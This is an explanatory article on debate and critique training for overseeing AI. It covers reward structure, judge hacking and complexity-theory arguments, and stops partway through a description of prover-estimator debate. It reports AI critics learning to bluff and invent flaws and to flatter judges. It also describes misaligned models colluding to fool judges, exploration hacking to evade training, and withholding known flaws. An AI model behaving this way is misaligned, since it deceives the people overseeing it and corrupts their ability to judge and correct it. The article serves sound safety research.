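# Critique and debate training: whether it rewards persuasive arguments over truthful ones

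## How critique training and debate training work

Critique training and debate training are two ways of training AI models on tasks whose results people cannot reliably check. A model in the role of proposer gives an answer, a model in the role of critic argues about it, and a human or machine judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict. That verdict determines the reward used to train the models. Many papers call the proposer Alice and the critic Bob. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described the debate version at OpenAI, and researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere have since trained large language models with variants of it.

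### Why people cannot simply grade the work

Both methods use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Software can calculate the reward for an arithmetic problem or a program with good tests, but someone has to judge the quality of a research plan or a summary of a long document.

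People make predictable mistakes when they grade AI outputs. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point to biases in quick judgement, missing expertise (deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice may take knowledge of both medicine and law) and questions beyond people's capacity, such as which transit system would serve a city best. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, use the word "fuzzy" for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement errs systematically. Systematic errors are hard to fix because hiring more graders averages out random mistakes but doesn't remove a mistake they all share. Some outputs are also too long for people to grade at the pace of training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in the Google DeepMind blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that one attempt by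 an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

A critic is meant to find flaws so that the judge only has to check them. For example, a reader who would never have noticed that a construction plan relies on an expired permit can confirm it once someone points to the page. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original paper, compares this arrangement to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. But an objection can also be mistaken or misleading in ways the judge fails to see, and so can the reply to it. Irving and colleagues describe this regress and propose letting two models argue until the dispute comes down to a claim the judge can settle unaided.

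### The protocol of 2018

In the debate game, two models see the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. Each model is trained to raise its own probability of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one model's win is the other's loss.

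The running example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One player says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first player objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when a player no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. By then the judge has heard nothing about beaches or Alaskan summers, because a debate follows only one of a very large number of possible lines of argument. On this account, that line is informative because strong opponents chose it and because a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

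Neither player in this game has to defend a falsehood, since both choose their own answers. Some later experiments assigned the answers instead, to guarantee that the players disagreed. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) made their models argue for the right answer exactly half of the time.

Beth Barnes, an OpenAI researcher who had run debates between human players, explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that one transcript proves little by itself, because a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent was playing well and would have raised the relevant criticisms. The game is meant to supply a training signal, so that a model trained to win for long enough ends up giving correct answers.

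### One training step

Several experiments from 2026 give the two players unequal roles. A clear example is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the blog post. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which an AI model does the judging. A single step of the paper's training works as follows.

1. The model receives a competition-style mathematics problem and a prompt that puts it in the proposer's role. It reasons in a hidden scratchpad, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
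2. The same model, under a different prompt, takes the critic's role. It sees the problem and the visible solution, reasons in private, and writes a critique under a word limit of 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. A smaller model acts as judge. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique and votes on whether the proposer wins. It does this eight times independently.
4. The proposer's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
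5. The training algorithm updates the model on both roles. About half of each batch trains the proposer's turn and half the critic's, and both halves change the same weights. The judge's weights never change.

The two rewards always sum to one, which is equivalent to their summing to zero. Subtracting one half from each gives *r* − ½ and ½ − *r*, which sum to zero, and shifting every payoff by a constant does not change which moves are best. The experiment also penalizes exceeding the word limit and breaking the required format. In a longer version, the proposer gets another turn to rebut the critique, and the rebuttal earns the same *r* as the original solution.

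This calculation doesn't use the correct answer to the problem. The judge is instructed to decide by whether the final answer is correct, but the reward depends only on how the judge votes. A wrong solution that wins six votes therefore earns 0.75, the same as a right one.

### Critique training, debate training and consultancy

In debate training, two models learn by arguing against each other, so each faces an opponent that improves. Critique training uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for critiques that change the judge's verdict. The answers it critiques can come from a fixed collection, so it doesn't need an opponent that learns. Kenton and colleagues ran a side experiment with nearly the same setup. They trained only the critic, against fixed solutions, and rewarded it for leading the judge to the true verdict. That reward required an answer key, which a developer would not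 have for the tasks that motivate the method. Without a key, the developer can reward the critic only for changing the judge's verdict, whether or not the new verdict is true.

Researchers usually compare debate against a baseline called consultancy. One model argues for its answer, no other model responds, and the judge decides based on that argument. When the judge's verdict is also the reward, consultancy is ordinary training against a judge, which follows the five steps above without the critic.

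All of these differ from using debate only to answer questions, where two already trained models argue, a judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer, and no weights change. Many published experiments on debate are of this second kind. They test whether a debate helps the judge, but not what happens after models have had thousands of rounds to learn what fools that judge. Developers can also use both. To catch bad behaviour in a deployed system, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest first training the models by debate and then running full debates from time to time, because models that were already misaligned might otherwise collude to fool the judge.

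### Reward hacking and best-of-N sampling

Reward hacking happens when a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Any reward that only approximates the developer's aim leaves room for it. When the reward depends on a judge's verdict, the model can exploit the judge's errors, which is called judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues give flattery, bragging and misleading the user as examples of behaviour that judges tend to reward by mistake. The usual symptom is that the reward rises while the quality of the answers falls. Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the process counteracts it. The critic is meant to do this, but it also has a reward to hack. It can persuade the judge to reject a right answer, just as the proposer can persuade the judge to accept a wrong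 one.

Reinforcement learning on large models takes a lot of compute, so researchers sometimes study these pressures with best-of-N sampling, which needs less. The model writes N answers to a question, the judge scores them all, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. The model's weights don't change, but the selected answers shift towards whatever the judge scores highly, much as they would under training, and a larger N increases this pressure.

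*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, a 2026 paper from the research group Arcadia Alignment, applies best-of-n selection to both the proposer and the critic. The researchers collected 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. Selection favours the critiques that most reduce the proposer's chance of winning, and the solutions that hold up best against those critiques. Because the whole pool already exists, the researchers can calculate the effect of any amount of selection pressure without sampling again. If the judge's scores rank N answers from worst to best, and the procedure draws *n* of them with replacement and keeps the best, it selects the answer in place *k* with probability (*k*/N)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 answers and ten draws, it selects the judge's top-ranked answer about 18 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw.

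Best-of-N selects among answers to one question at a time, so it cannot show whether a model would learn a general habit that fools the judge on every question. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

### Two measures of success

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, regardless of the verdict. The two can move in opposite directions.

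The proposer can keep improving even as the judge becomes less accurate. In an invented example with 100 problems, the proposer gets 60 right early in training. The judge accepts 50 of those and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong answers, so 80 of its verdicts are correct. Later the proposer gets 80 right, but the critic has become so harsh that the judge accepts only 40 of them, while it rejects all 20 wrong answers. The judge's accuracy has fallen from 80 to 60 per cent, but the reward still favours right answers because the judge accepts half of them and none of the wrong ones.

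Kenton and colleagues score the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdict and truth always agree and 0 when they are unrelated. Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. If 90 per cent of answers are right, a judge that accepts every answer is correct 90 per cent of the time without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The researchers define reward hacking as a decline in the coefficient over training. In the invented case it falls from 0.58 to 0.41, which would count as hacking even though the proposer improved.

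Which measure matters depends on which output the developer intends to use. Irving and colleagues observed that a trained system can give its answer without going on to debate it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only the proposer's first response in deployment. They liken the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, so long as its attacks leave the proposer with no better option than a correct answer. On that view, proposer accuracy is the measure that matters, and Arcadia Alignment adopts it too. A developer who wants to use the critiques themselves, such as bug reports from a model that reviews code, also needs to know whether they are true, which proposer accuracy does not show.

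Even proposer accuracy is a narrow measure in these experiments, because it depends only on whether the final answer matches a key. A solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as a success.

### What stands in for people and for hard tasks

The research is motivated by the problem of people overseeing systems that outperform them on tasks nobody can grade. This situation is awkward to study, so most experiments make two substitutions.

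A weaker model takes the place of the human judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Working alone, the judge solved about 67 per cent of the validation problems. The trained model started just below that level and soon passed it. Other experiments give the judge less information than the debaters. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Arnesen, Rein and Michael let only the debaters read the story that a question was about. People can also play every part. Barnes told Filan that her debaters knew physics and that her judges, recruited online, mostly did not.

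A small model used in place of a human judge may fail in different places from a person, partly because it shares much of its design and training data with the larger model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, however, expect laboratories to use current models to judge the training of their successors, with people writing the rules of the debate and auditing the outcome. If they are right, experiments with a model judge match what laboratories will do in practice, which is a stronger reason for using one than convenience. Even in the 2018 proposal, a model trained to predict human verdicts judged most debates, because human time is expensive.

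Researchers substitute tasks with known answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, for tasks without them so that they can see whether a persuasive answer was also correct. They use the answer key only to measure results, not for training, because a developer who had a key for a real task would train on it directly and wouldn't need a judge. Arcadia Alignment reasons that a protocol that brings no improvement on checkable tasks will almost certainly bring none on fuzzy ones. Success on checkable tasks is weaker evidence than failure, because a judge of mathematics can sometimes rework the problem for itself. Kenton and colleagues warn that without such a check, plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones.

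### Persuasion and knowledge

Pfau's *Auditing LMs with counterfactual search* raises two doubts about reinforcement learning that simply asks for critiques. The first is that the training may favour persuasion over truth. The reward measures what convinces the judge, so a critic might learn arguments that are convincing but incorrect. The second is that the training may not bring out what the model already knows. Pfau imagines a model that knows about a subtle flaw in a plan and knows that people would overlook it. When asked for critiques, the model could produce a long list of true objections without ever mentioning the flaw.

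## Four properties of an argument: persuasive, true, relevant, and known to the model

One of Pfau's two doubts is about saying something false, and the other is about leaving out something true. Distinguishing such cases requires four properties. In the definitions below, "the input under review" means the question together with the proposer's answer.

### Definitions

A critique is *persuasive* to a particular judge if it changes how likely that judge is to reject an answer. If the judge rejects an answer 10 per cent of the time unaided and 70 per cent of the time after reading the critique, the critique has raised the rejection rate by 60 percentage points. The same critique might have no effect on another judge.

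A critique is *true* if its claims hold. Most critiques make several claims, and some may hold while others don't. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which describes OpenAI's work on models that review code, compares two possible critiques of one faulty program. One describes a serious bug correctly but adds a false claim. The other makes no false claims but raises only two quibbles. Paid reviewers rated separately whether a critique caught a known bug, whether it left out any severe problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

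Truth also differs from what a judge can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim plus a witness, which is evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique is valid if a given verifier upholds the witness within a fixed budget. Validity is easier to measure than truth, but a true claim that takes too long to check does not count as valid, and a careless verifier could uphold a false one.

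A critique is *relevant* if its claims would, if true, be a reason to change the verdict on the particular answer under review. Relevance therefore doesn't depend on whether the claims are true. "This code needs more tests" is usually irrelevant because it applies to almost any program.

Finally, a critique *expresses latent knowledge* if it states something the model already relied on before anyone asked it for a critique. Two models could write the same sentence when only one of them knew the fact beforehand. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) came close to measuring this property in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained each model to say whether an answer contains a flaw, write the flaw out, and judge whether a given critique is valid and helpful. As the models grew, their ability to write critiques showed no clear sign of catching up with their ability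 to tell flawed answers from sound ones. The researchers concluded that even large models may know relevant things that they do not put into critiques. That is a reasonable reading, but a model can also tell that an answer is probably wrong without having identified the flaw, so further experiments are needed to separate what the model already knew from what it worked out when asked for a critique.

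### Four critiques of one program

McAleese and colleagues discuss a task in which a model must write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". In a simplified version of the model's answer, the function converts the path to its full form, which removes detours such as "..". It then uses startswith() to check that the path begins with "/safedir".

The check is faulty. A file in "/safedir_old" passes because the directory's name begins with the same eight characters. A symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file) inside "/safedir" also passes when it points outside that directory. OpenAI's critic raised both problems in a single comment. The table lists them separately and adds two invented critiques. The percentages are also invented, and are for a judge that rejects the program 10 per cent of the time when it reads no critique.

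| Critique | Judge rejects the program | True | Relevant | Already known to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff: "The function ignores '..', so '/safedir/../etc/passwd' opens the password file." | 80% | No | Yes | No |
| Quibble: "The function hard-codes the directory name instead of using a named constant." | 20% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Link flaw: "A symbolic link inside '/safedir' can open a file outside it." | 70% | Yes | Yes | No |
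| Prefix flaw: "Files in '/safedir_old' pass the check." | 70% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column assumes that the model found the link flaw only while writing its critique. It already knew about the prefix flaw, and when it writes such checks itself, it compares whole directory names instead of using startswith().

The critic's reward depends only on the percentages. The bluff earns more than either real flaw, and the two real flaws earn the same, so the reward doesn't favour the one the model already knew about. The bluff also leads the judge to the correct verdict, since the program is faulty. This would count as a success in terms of judge accuracy, but a programmer who acted on the bluff would guard against ".." and leave both real flaws unfixed.

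Rewarding a model for the correct verdict still leaves room for invented flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, the verifier, to list the problems in a mathematical proof and then score the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is a human expert's. They found that, on a flawed proof, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score and making up the problems.

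Their remedy was a second model that checks whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score, or in other words, whether the analysis is true and relevant. They trained it on experts' ratings of earlier analyses and multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating, so an analysis rated 0 gets no reward even if the score is right. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the model that gave these ratings also supplied part of the reward, so some of the rise may reflect that model's preferences. The method also needs experts who can tell real problems from invented ones, and it gives the verifier no more reward for a flaw it already knew about than for one it has just worked out.

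### How a rebuttal changes the incentive

Opponents can also reduce the reward for bluffing. Suppose a critic of a faulty answer can offer either a true critique, which convinces the judge 70 per cent of the time, or a bluff, which convinces it 80 per cent of the time. The expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.8, so training makes bluffs more common. If the proposer is then allowed a rebuttal, and it exposes half of the bluffs that would have succeeded, the bluff's success rate falls to 40 per cent. The true critique still succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so training now favours it.

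The result depends on how rebuttals affect both kinds of critique. Let *t* and *b* be the success rates of the true critique and the bluff without a rebuttal. Let *d* and *e* be the shares of those successes that a rebuttal overturns. The true critique pays better when

*t*(1 − *d*) > *b*(1 − *e*).

The example sets *d* to zero, so rebuttals never overturn a successful true critique. On that assumption, true critiques work more often than bluffs if rebuttals expose more than one successful bluff in eight. But a proposer defending a wrong answer also has reason to attack true critiques. If rebuttals overturn half of the successes of both kinds, the bluff again works more often, 40 per cent of the time compared with 35 per cent for the true critique.

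It is unclear how safe that assumption is. In one transcript from Kenton and colleagues, the proposer had solved an equation correctly, and the critic urged the judge to scrutinize a derivative without naming any error in it. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and a deliberately weakened judge accepted the solution. But rebuttals in the same experiment also came to rely on capital letters and accusations against the critic, which could work equally well against a true critique. The blog post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* uses the term "pseudo-defeater" for a reply that convinces the judge at first but is unsound. It considers the possibility that every argument has one, which setting *d* to zero rules out. Its author later added a note reconsidering that part of the post's analysis.

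The example makes other assumptions too:

- The critic can find a true flaw as easily as it can invent one.
- The success rates stay fixed, although in training both players keep learning.
- The answer has a flaw to find. If the answer is correct, the critic can only concede or bluff, and a bluff that works 40 per cent of the time earns more than a concession.

Because of the last point, a rebuttal that makes truth the better choice on faulty answers does not produce an honest critic overall.

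### Whether the critic may lie

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept a critic that lies because they deploy only the proposer's first answer. This can work with the same numbers as before. With a rebuttal, the critic defeats wrong answers 70 per cent of the time by telling the truth and right answers 40 per cent of the time by bluffing. The proposer's average reward is therefore 0.3 for a wrong answer and 0.6 for a right one, so it does better by being right even though the critic lies about every right answer. Without a rebuttal, if bluffs work equally well on all answers, the critic always bluffs and wins 80 per cent of the time. The proposer then averages 0.2 whatever it writes, so it has no reason to be right. The critic's lies are therefore tolerable for training the proposer if they succeed less often against right answers than the critic's best attack succeeds against wrong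 ones.

One objection is that bluffs displace criticism of real flaws. In the case without a rebuttal, the critic never mentions a real flaw, because bluffing earns a higher reward. In the Google DeepMind team's experiment, critics bluffed often enough that the researchers had to cap the length of critiques. In early runs without a cap, the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers fear that the cap also keeps out substantive criticism, since a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain, and that the judge may then miss such errors. Even someone who cares only about the proposer therefore has reason to want fewer bluffs, if the cap that limits bluffing also cuts off true critiques.

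Other researchers want to hold the critic itself to a standard of honesty. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, recommend rewarding critics for falsifiable checks instead of generic disagreement. They would let critics agree with the proposer and let judges conclude that neither side has supported its case. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael (2024), a co-author of the 2024 self-play study, was asked whether rewarding wins teaches models to manipulate. He called this a common worry and answered that the other debater has to point out the lies. He added that the judge could accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith, under rules that the opponent helps to enforce. That would make bluffs succeed less often, provided the judge can recognise bad faith.

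Prompting critics to be honest is not enough to make them honest. Kenton and colleagues gave some critics an "Honest Broker" prompt, which told them to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered. The reward was still 1 − *r*, so these critics learned the same adversarial behaviour as critics prompted to attack.

The critic's honesty also matters because one set of weights plays both roles in this experiment, so the model that developers deploy as proposer has also practised bluffing as critic. The researchers measured the model's accuracy in mathematics but did not test whether the bluffing carries over to other work. They list the effect of debate training on deception as an open question.

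However, a developer who penalises every false claim may get a critic that says less and misses more real bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented bugs more often also caught more of the real ones. They did not know which balance between inventing bugs and missing real ones would be best for training.

### The critic as adviser

The dispute looks different when the critic is itself the product, for example a model that reviews a programmer's code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe such a reviewer at OpenAI. They accept over-sensitive checks during training, where catching as many mistakes as possible matters most, but say that a deployed reviewer has the inverse priorities. They want each comment to maximise

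P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm),

where each C is a cost to the people involved. As an invented case, suppose a real bug caught early saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment that is correct with probability 0.9 is worth 54 − 10 − 2 = 42 minutes. If the critic bluffs so often that only a quarter of its comments are correct, each one costs the programmer 10 minutes on average. At these prices a comment has to be correct more than 37.5 per cent of the time to be worth reading.

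The case for tolerating lies assumes that the critiques are thrown away, so it does not extend to this use. A critic that has learned to bluff may have helped to train the proposer and still be a poor adviser. Trębacz and colleagues reach a similar view from practice. They warn that using a single verifier for both purposes risks failure in both, and they train the reviewer as a separate task. They report that programmers change their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. That is encouraging, but the figure measures how often a comment persuaded someone to act rather than whether it was true.

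Requiring the adviser to be honest stops it from bluffing but doesn't solve the other problems in the table. The quibble about the hard-coded name is true, but it saves no time and takes 10 minutes to check, so it is worth −10 minutes, the same as an average comment from the bluffing critic. Trębacz and colleagues also note that correct comments on style can do more harm than good. An honest adviser can still report the link flaw, which it has just worked out, and leave out the prefix flaw, which it knew about from the start. Everything it says is true and relevant, but the programmer fixes only the links and releases a function that still opens files in "/safedir_old".

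## The argument that competition makes truth the winning strategy

The example of the bluff and the rebuttal relied on the assumption that a true critique survives every reply. Irving and colleagues expect something similar in debate generally. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, though they think experiments are needed to test whether this holds in any particular setting.

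### Four premises

Getting from this claim to honest models takes four premises:

1. Every false claim has a refutation that the judge can recognise.
2. The opponent can find that refutation.
3. Training brings both players close to their best possible play.
4. The judge responds to what the players argue and not to how they phrase it.

An honest player should beat a lying one more often than not if lies have recognisable refutations, opponents find those refutations, and style does not distort the verdict. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. If the rules treat the players alike, for example by drawing lots for who speaks first, each wins half the time at equilibrium, because a player who won less often could do better by copying the other's strategy.

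Suppose one honest strategy wins 60 per cent of debates against any lie and at least half against other honest play. If a player lies in a tenth of its debates, its opponent can switch to the honest strategy and win 60 per cent of that tenth and at least half of the rest, for a total of at least 51 per cent. Because the opponent gains by switching, the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies however small the honest strategy's advantage over lies, so in any equilibrium both players are always honest. But if some lie beats the honest strategy 55 per cent of the time, a similar calculation rules out an equilibrium in which both players are always honest.

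### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues support their claim with an analogy from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory it takes to solve problems. They replace the human judge with a program H that never makes a mistake but must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

Alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If a player may show it a solution, it can also settle the questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find. An opponent extends its reach further. The first player makes a statement *x*, the second replies with *y*, and the first player's case holds if some *x* satisfies H whatever the reply:

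∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

where *q* is the question. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". Once the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect players enable the judge to settle every question in PSPACE. This class contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long.

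Counting prime numbers shows how little the judge has to check. Suppose the proposer claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. The proposer has to give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are four and two, so to reach seven it must lie about at least one half, and it claims four and three. The critic picks the upper half. The proposer claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and the critic picks 9 to 12. The proposer then claims one prime in each pair of numbers, and the critic picks 9 and 10. The proposer now has to say which of those two is prime, and the judge checks that single number. Checking a count of the primes up to a billion this way would take about 30 halvings.

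The critic won because it knew the true counts. Finding them for large ranges takes an enormous amount of computation. The theorem assumes that the players have as much computation as they need, that they play perfectly, and that the judge is infallible. These assumptions include most of the premises above, so Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". They also found that halving fails for processes with random steps, such as a simulation of the weather, because a dishonest player can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

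### The image experiment of 2018

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough for a test, so the researchers used images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a small neural network, the judge, to identify a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, chosen at random. Two players who could see the whole image then took turns revealing bright pixels to the judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

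Each player was an untrained search program that tried 10,000 continuations before every move and could consult the judge during this search. In one version, the liar had to commit to a single wrong digit at the start. It played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and was counted as the winner if it fooled the judge in any of them. In the other version, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could change its lie during the game.

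| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar can adapt | Honest wins, liar commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The honest player did much worse when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance. With four pixels, an honest player who moved first won only 51.0 per cent of games against such a liar. When the liar did have to commit, its successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that their rules caused this. Players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not refute the lie by pointing to the dark area where an 8 would have had ink.

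The experiment supports the idea that honesty can win when both players play well. It doesn't test whether training would produce such players, because a search program with direct access to the judge chose their moves. The evidence was also unusually trustworthy, since players could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them.

### Interested parties who cannot lie

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts had already studied a version of this problem in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). They modelled a decision-maker who depends on informed parties with a stake in the decision. The parties can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify their claims. Under these conditions, competition between parties with sufficiently opposed interests can lead even a naive decision-maker to the decision that full information would have produced.

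Suppose a factory emits 40 tonnes of a pollutant a year, and both the company and a campaign group hold records that prove it. The campaigners will produce the records if the regulator believes the figure is 20, and the company will produce them if the regulator believes it is 60, so both sides have reason to stay silent only when the regulator believes the true figure.

Debate training gives the players opposed interests, but it doesn't stop them from making things up. The argument no longer works if the company can say 20, the campaigners can say 60, and the regulator can't read the records. The MNIST game is close to the economists' model, but a free-text debate is close to it only where the judge can check the statements that decide the matter, such as a quotation from a document or the output of a program.

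### Objections to the premises

A judge may fail to recognise a refutation because it involves ideas the judge doesn't have. Irving and colleagues reply that people can often check the form of an inference without understanding its terms. Someone who has never met a "left adjoint" can still follow that if left adjoints are unique, and one object is the left adjoint of another unique object, then the first object is unique too. They admit that this will leave readers uneasy, and checking form is of little use for informal reasoning, where form rarely settles whether an inference is sound. For questions that a debate can't resolve, they would let a player argue that nobody can know the answer and reward it if the argument holds up. The reward has to be balanced carefully, since debate becomes useless if pleading ignorance always wins.

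Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, raise two further problems. Some truths may be knowable only from experience with many cases, as with a researcher's sense of which projects will work, and have no compelling step-by-step defence. A false conclusion may also have a defence that looks sound. For example, the proposer could use a word in different senses in different parts of its argument, and a judge who sees only one part could not notice. Cross-examination, in which separate copies of a model answer questions without seeing each other's replies, could expose the inconsistency.

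The opponent may also be too weak to find a refutation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two models of equal ability, one of which is truthful. Self-play largely ensures equal ability, because both roles use the same weights. Truthfulness is meant to follow from the incentives, so the argument does not assume it. Chen and colleagues recognise this, and their objection comes down to doubt about whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

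Even if honesty wins under best play, training may not get close to best play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both players become honest and forget how to catch lies because they no longer meet any. A player that starts lying again can then win. Training against a pool of earlier opponents can sometimes prevent this. Buhl and colleagues worry more about exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain successful strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a critic might never use a certain kind of counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. They list several possible safeguards but say they do not know how to get a firm guarantee.

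The judge may also be swayed by style or by its existing beliefs. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, choosing people who judge well, and letting the opponent point out manipulation. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share, and the opponent's warning still has to persuade the same judge.

### Errors that neither player can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a different difficulty in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest player can build a long argument that both players know is wrong somewhere, though neither can find the error. Barnes had seen such arguments in debates between people.

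In the standard example, the proposer claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two big primes. The proposer divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false. Both players know this because they have run the Miller–Rabin test, which can quickly show that a number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. But neither knows which claim is false, because nobody knows an efficient way to factor such a number.

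The critic has to choose one range to dispute and has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the one that contains the error. The proposer then divides that range into ten, and the critic chooses again. The critic's chance of choosing correctly in all five rounds is one in 100,000, so a lying proposer almost always wins.

In this case the critic could explain the test to the judge. The problem is serious when the judge cannot assess the critic's grounds for doubt, such as a trained model's sense that the conclusion is wrong. Even a fair judge who is immune to rhetoric can then reward the wrong player. If the judge accepts every argument whose error the critic can't locate, a debater can win by obfuscating. But if the judge takes the critic's word that there must be an error somewhere, the critic can defeat every long argument, including the sound ones.

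### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to make the proposer write everything down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, propose a protocol whose simplest version works like this:

1. The players receive a procedure for answering the question. It may be in ordinary language, and some steps may call for human judgement.
2. The proposer carries out the procedure and records every step.
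3. The critic names a step that it considers wrong.
4. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If the step is right, the proposer wins.

A person could check any single step, so a critic that can predict human judgements can go through the steps and find any error. The critic's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the record, while the number of human judgements stays constant. "Doubly efficient" refers to these limits on the work of both the honest player and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest player wins within these limits even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

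The protocol rules out the argument about factors because the proposer would have to record every division it claims leaves a remainder. For a number with hundreds of digits, that list would be too long for any computer to write.

Because people disagree, a second version allows for judgements that vary. In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the procedure says to leave out studies with clear flaws in their methods. The proposer leaves one out and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would call it flawed. If the critic objects, raters examine the study, and the proposer wins if roughly three-quarters call it flawed. When the procedure needs a random outcome, both players contribute to the random number, which prevents the trick with random steps that defeated the 2018 protocol.

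The guarantee for this version is weaker: the verdict is correct at least 60 per cent of the time, though repeating the debate can raise that rate. The guarantee also requires that small errors do not build up, so if the probability of each human judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by no more than *K*δ. The number of ratings needed grows with *K*². The constants are far from practical, since even with *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

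The main limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that the model must be able to produce a complete argument in which a human could check every step. A model that has learned from experience to recognise a bad plan, but cannot spell out its reasons, cannot use that knowledge in the debate. The theorems also take human judgement as the standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to judges who are wrong about some questions.

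### Prover-estimator debate

The 2018 protocol was attractive because players could go straight to the disputed point, an advantage that is lost with full records. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep this advantage without forcing the critic to find hidden errors. Their critic, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The proposer, called the prover, has to show that the estimator is wrong.

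1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The proposer says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right. It also splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The protocol compares the estimator's first probability with what the new ones imply. The proposer gains in proportion to the gap if it named the right direction and loses if it named the wrong one.
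5. The proposer picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim's probability.
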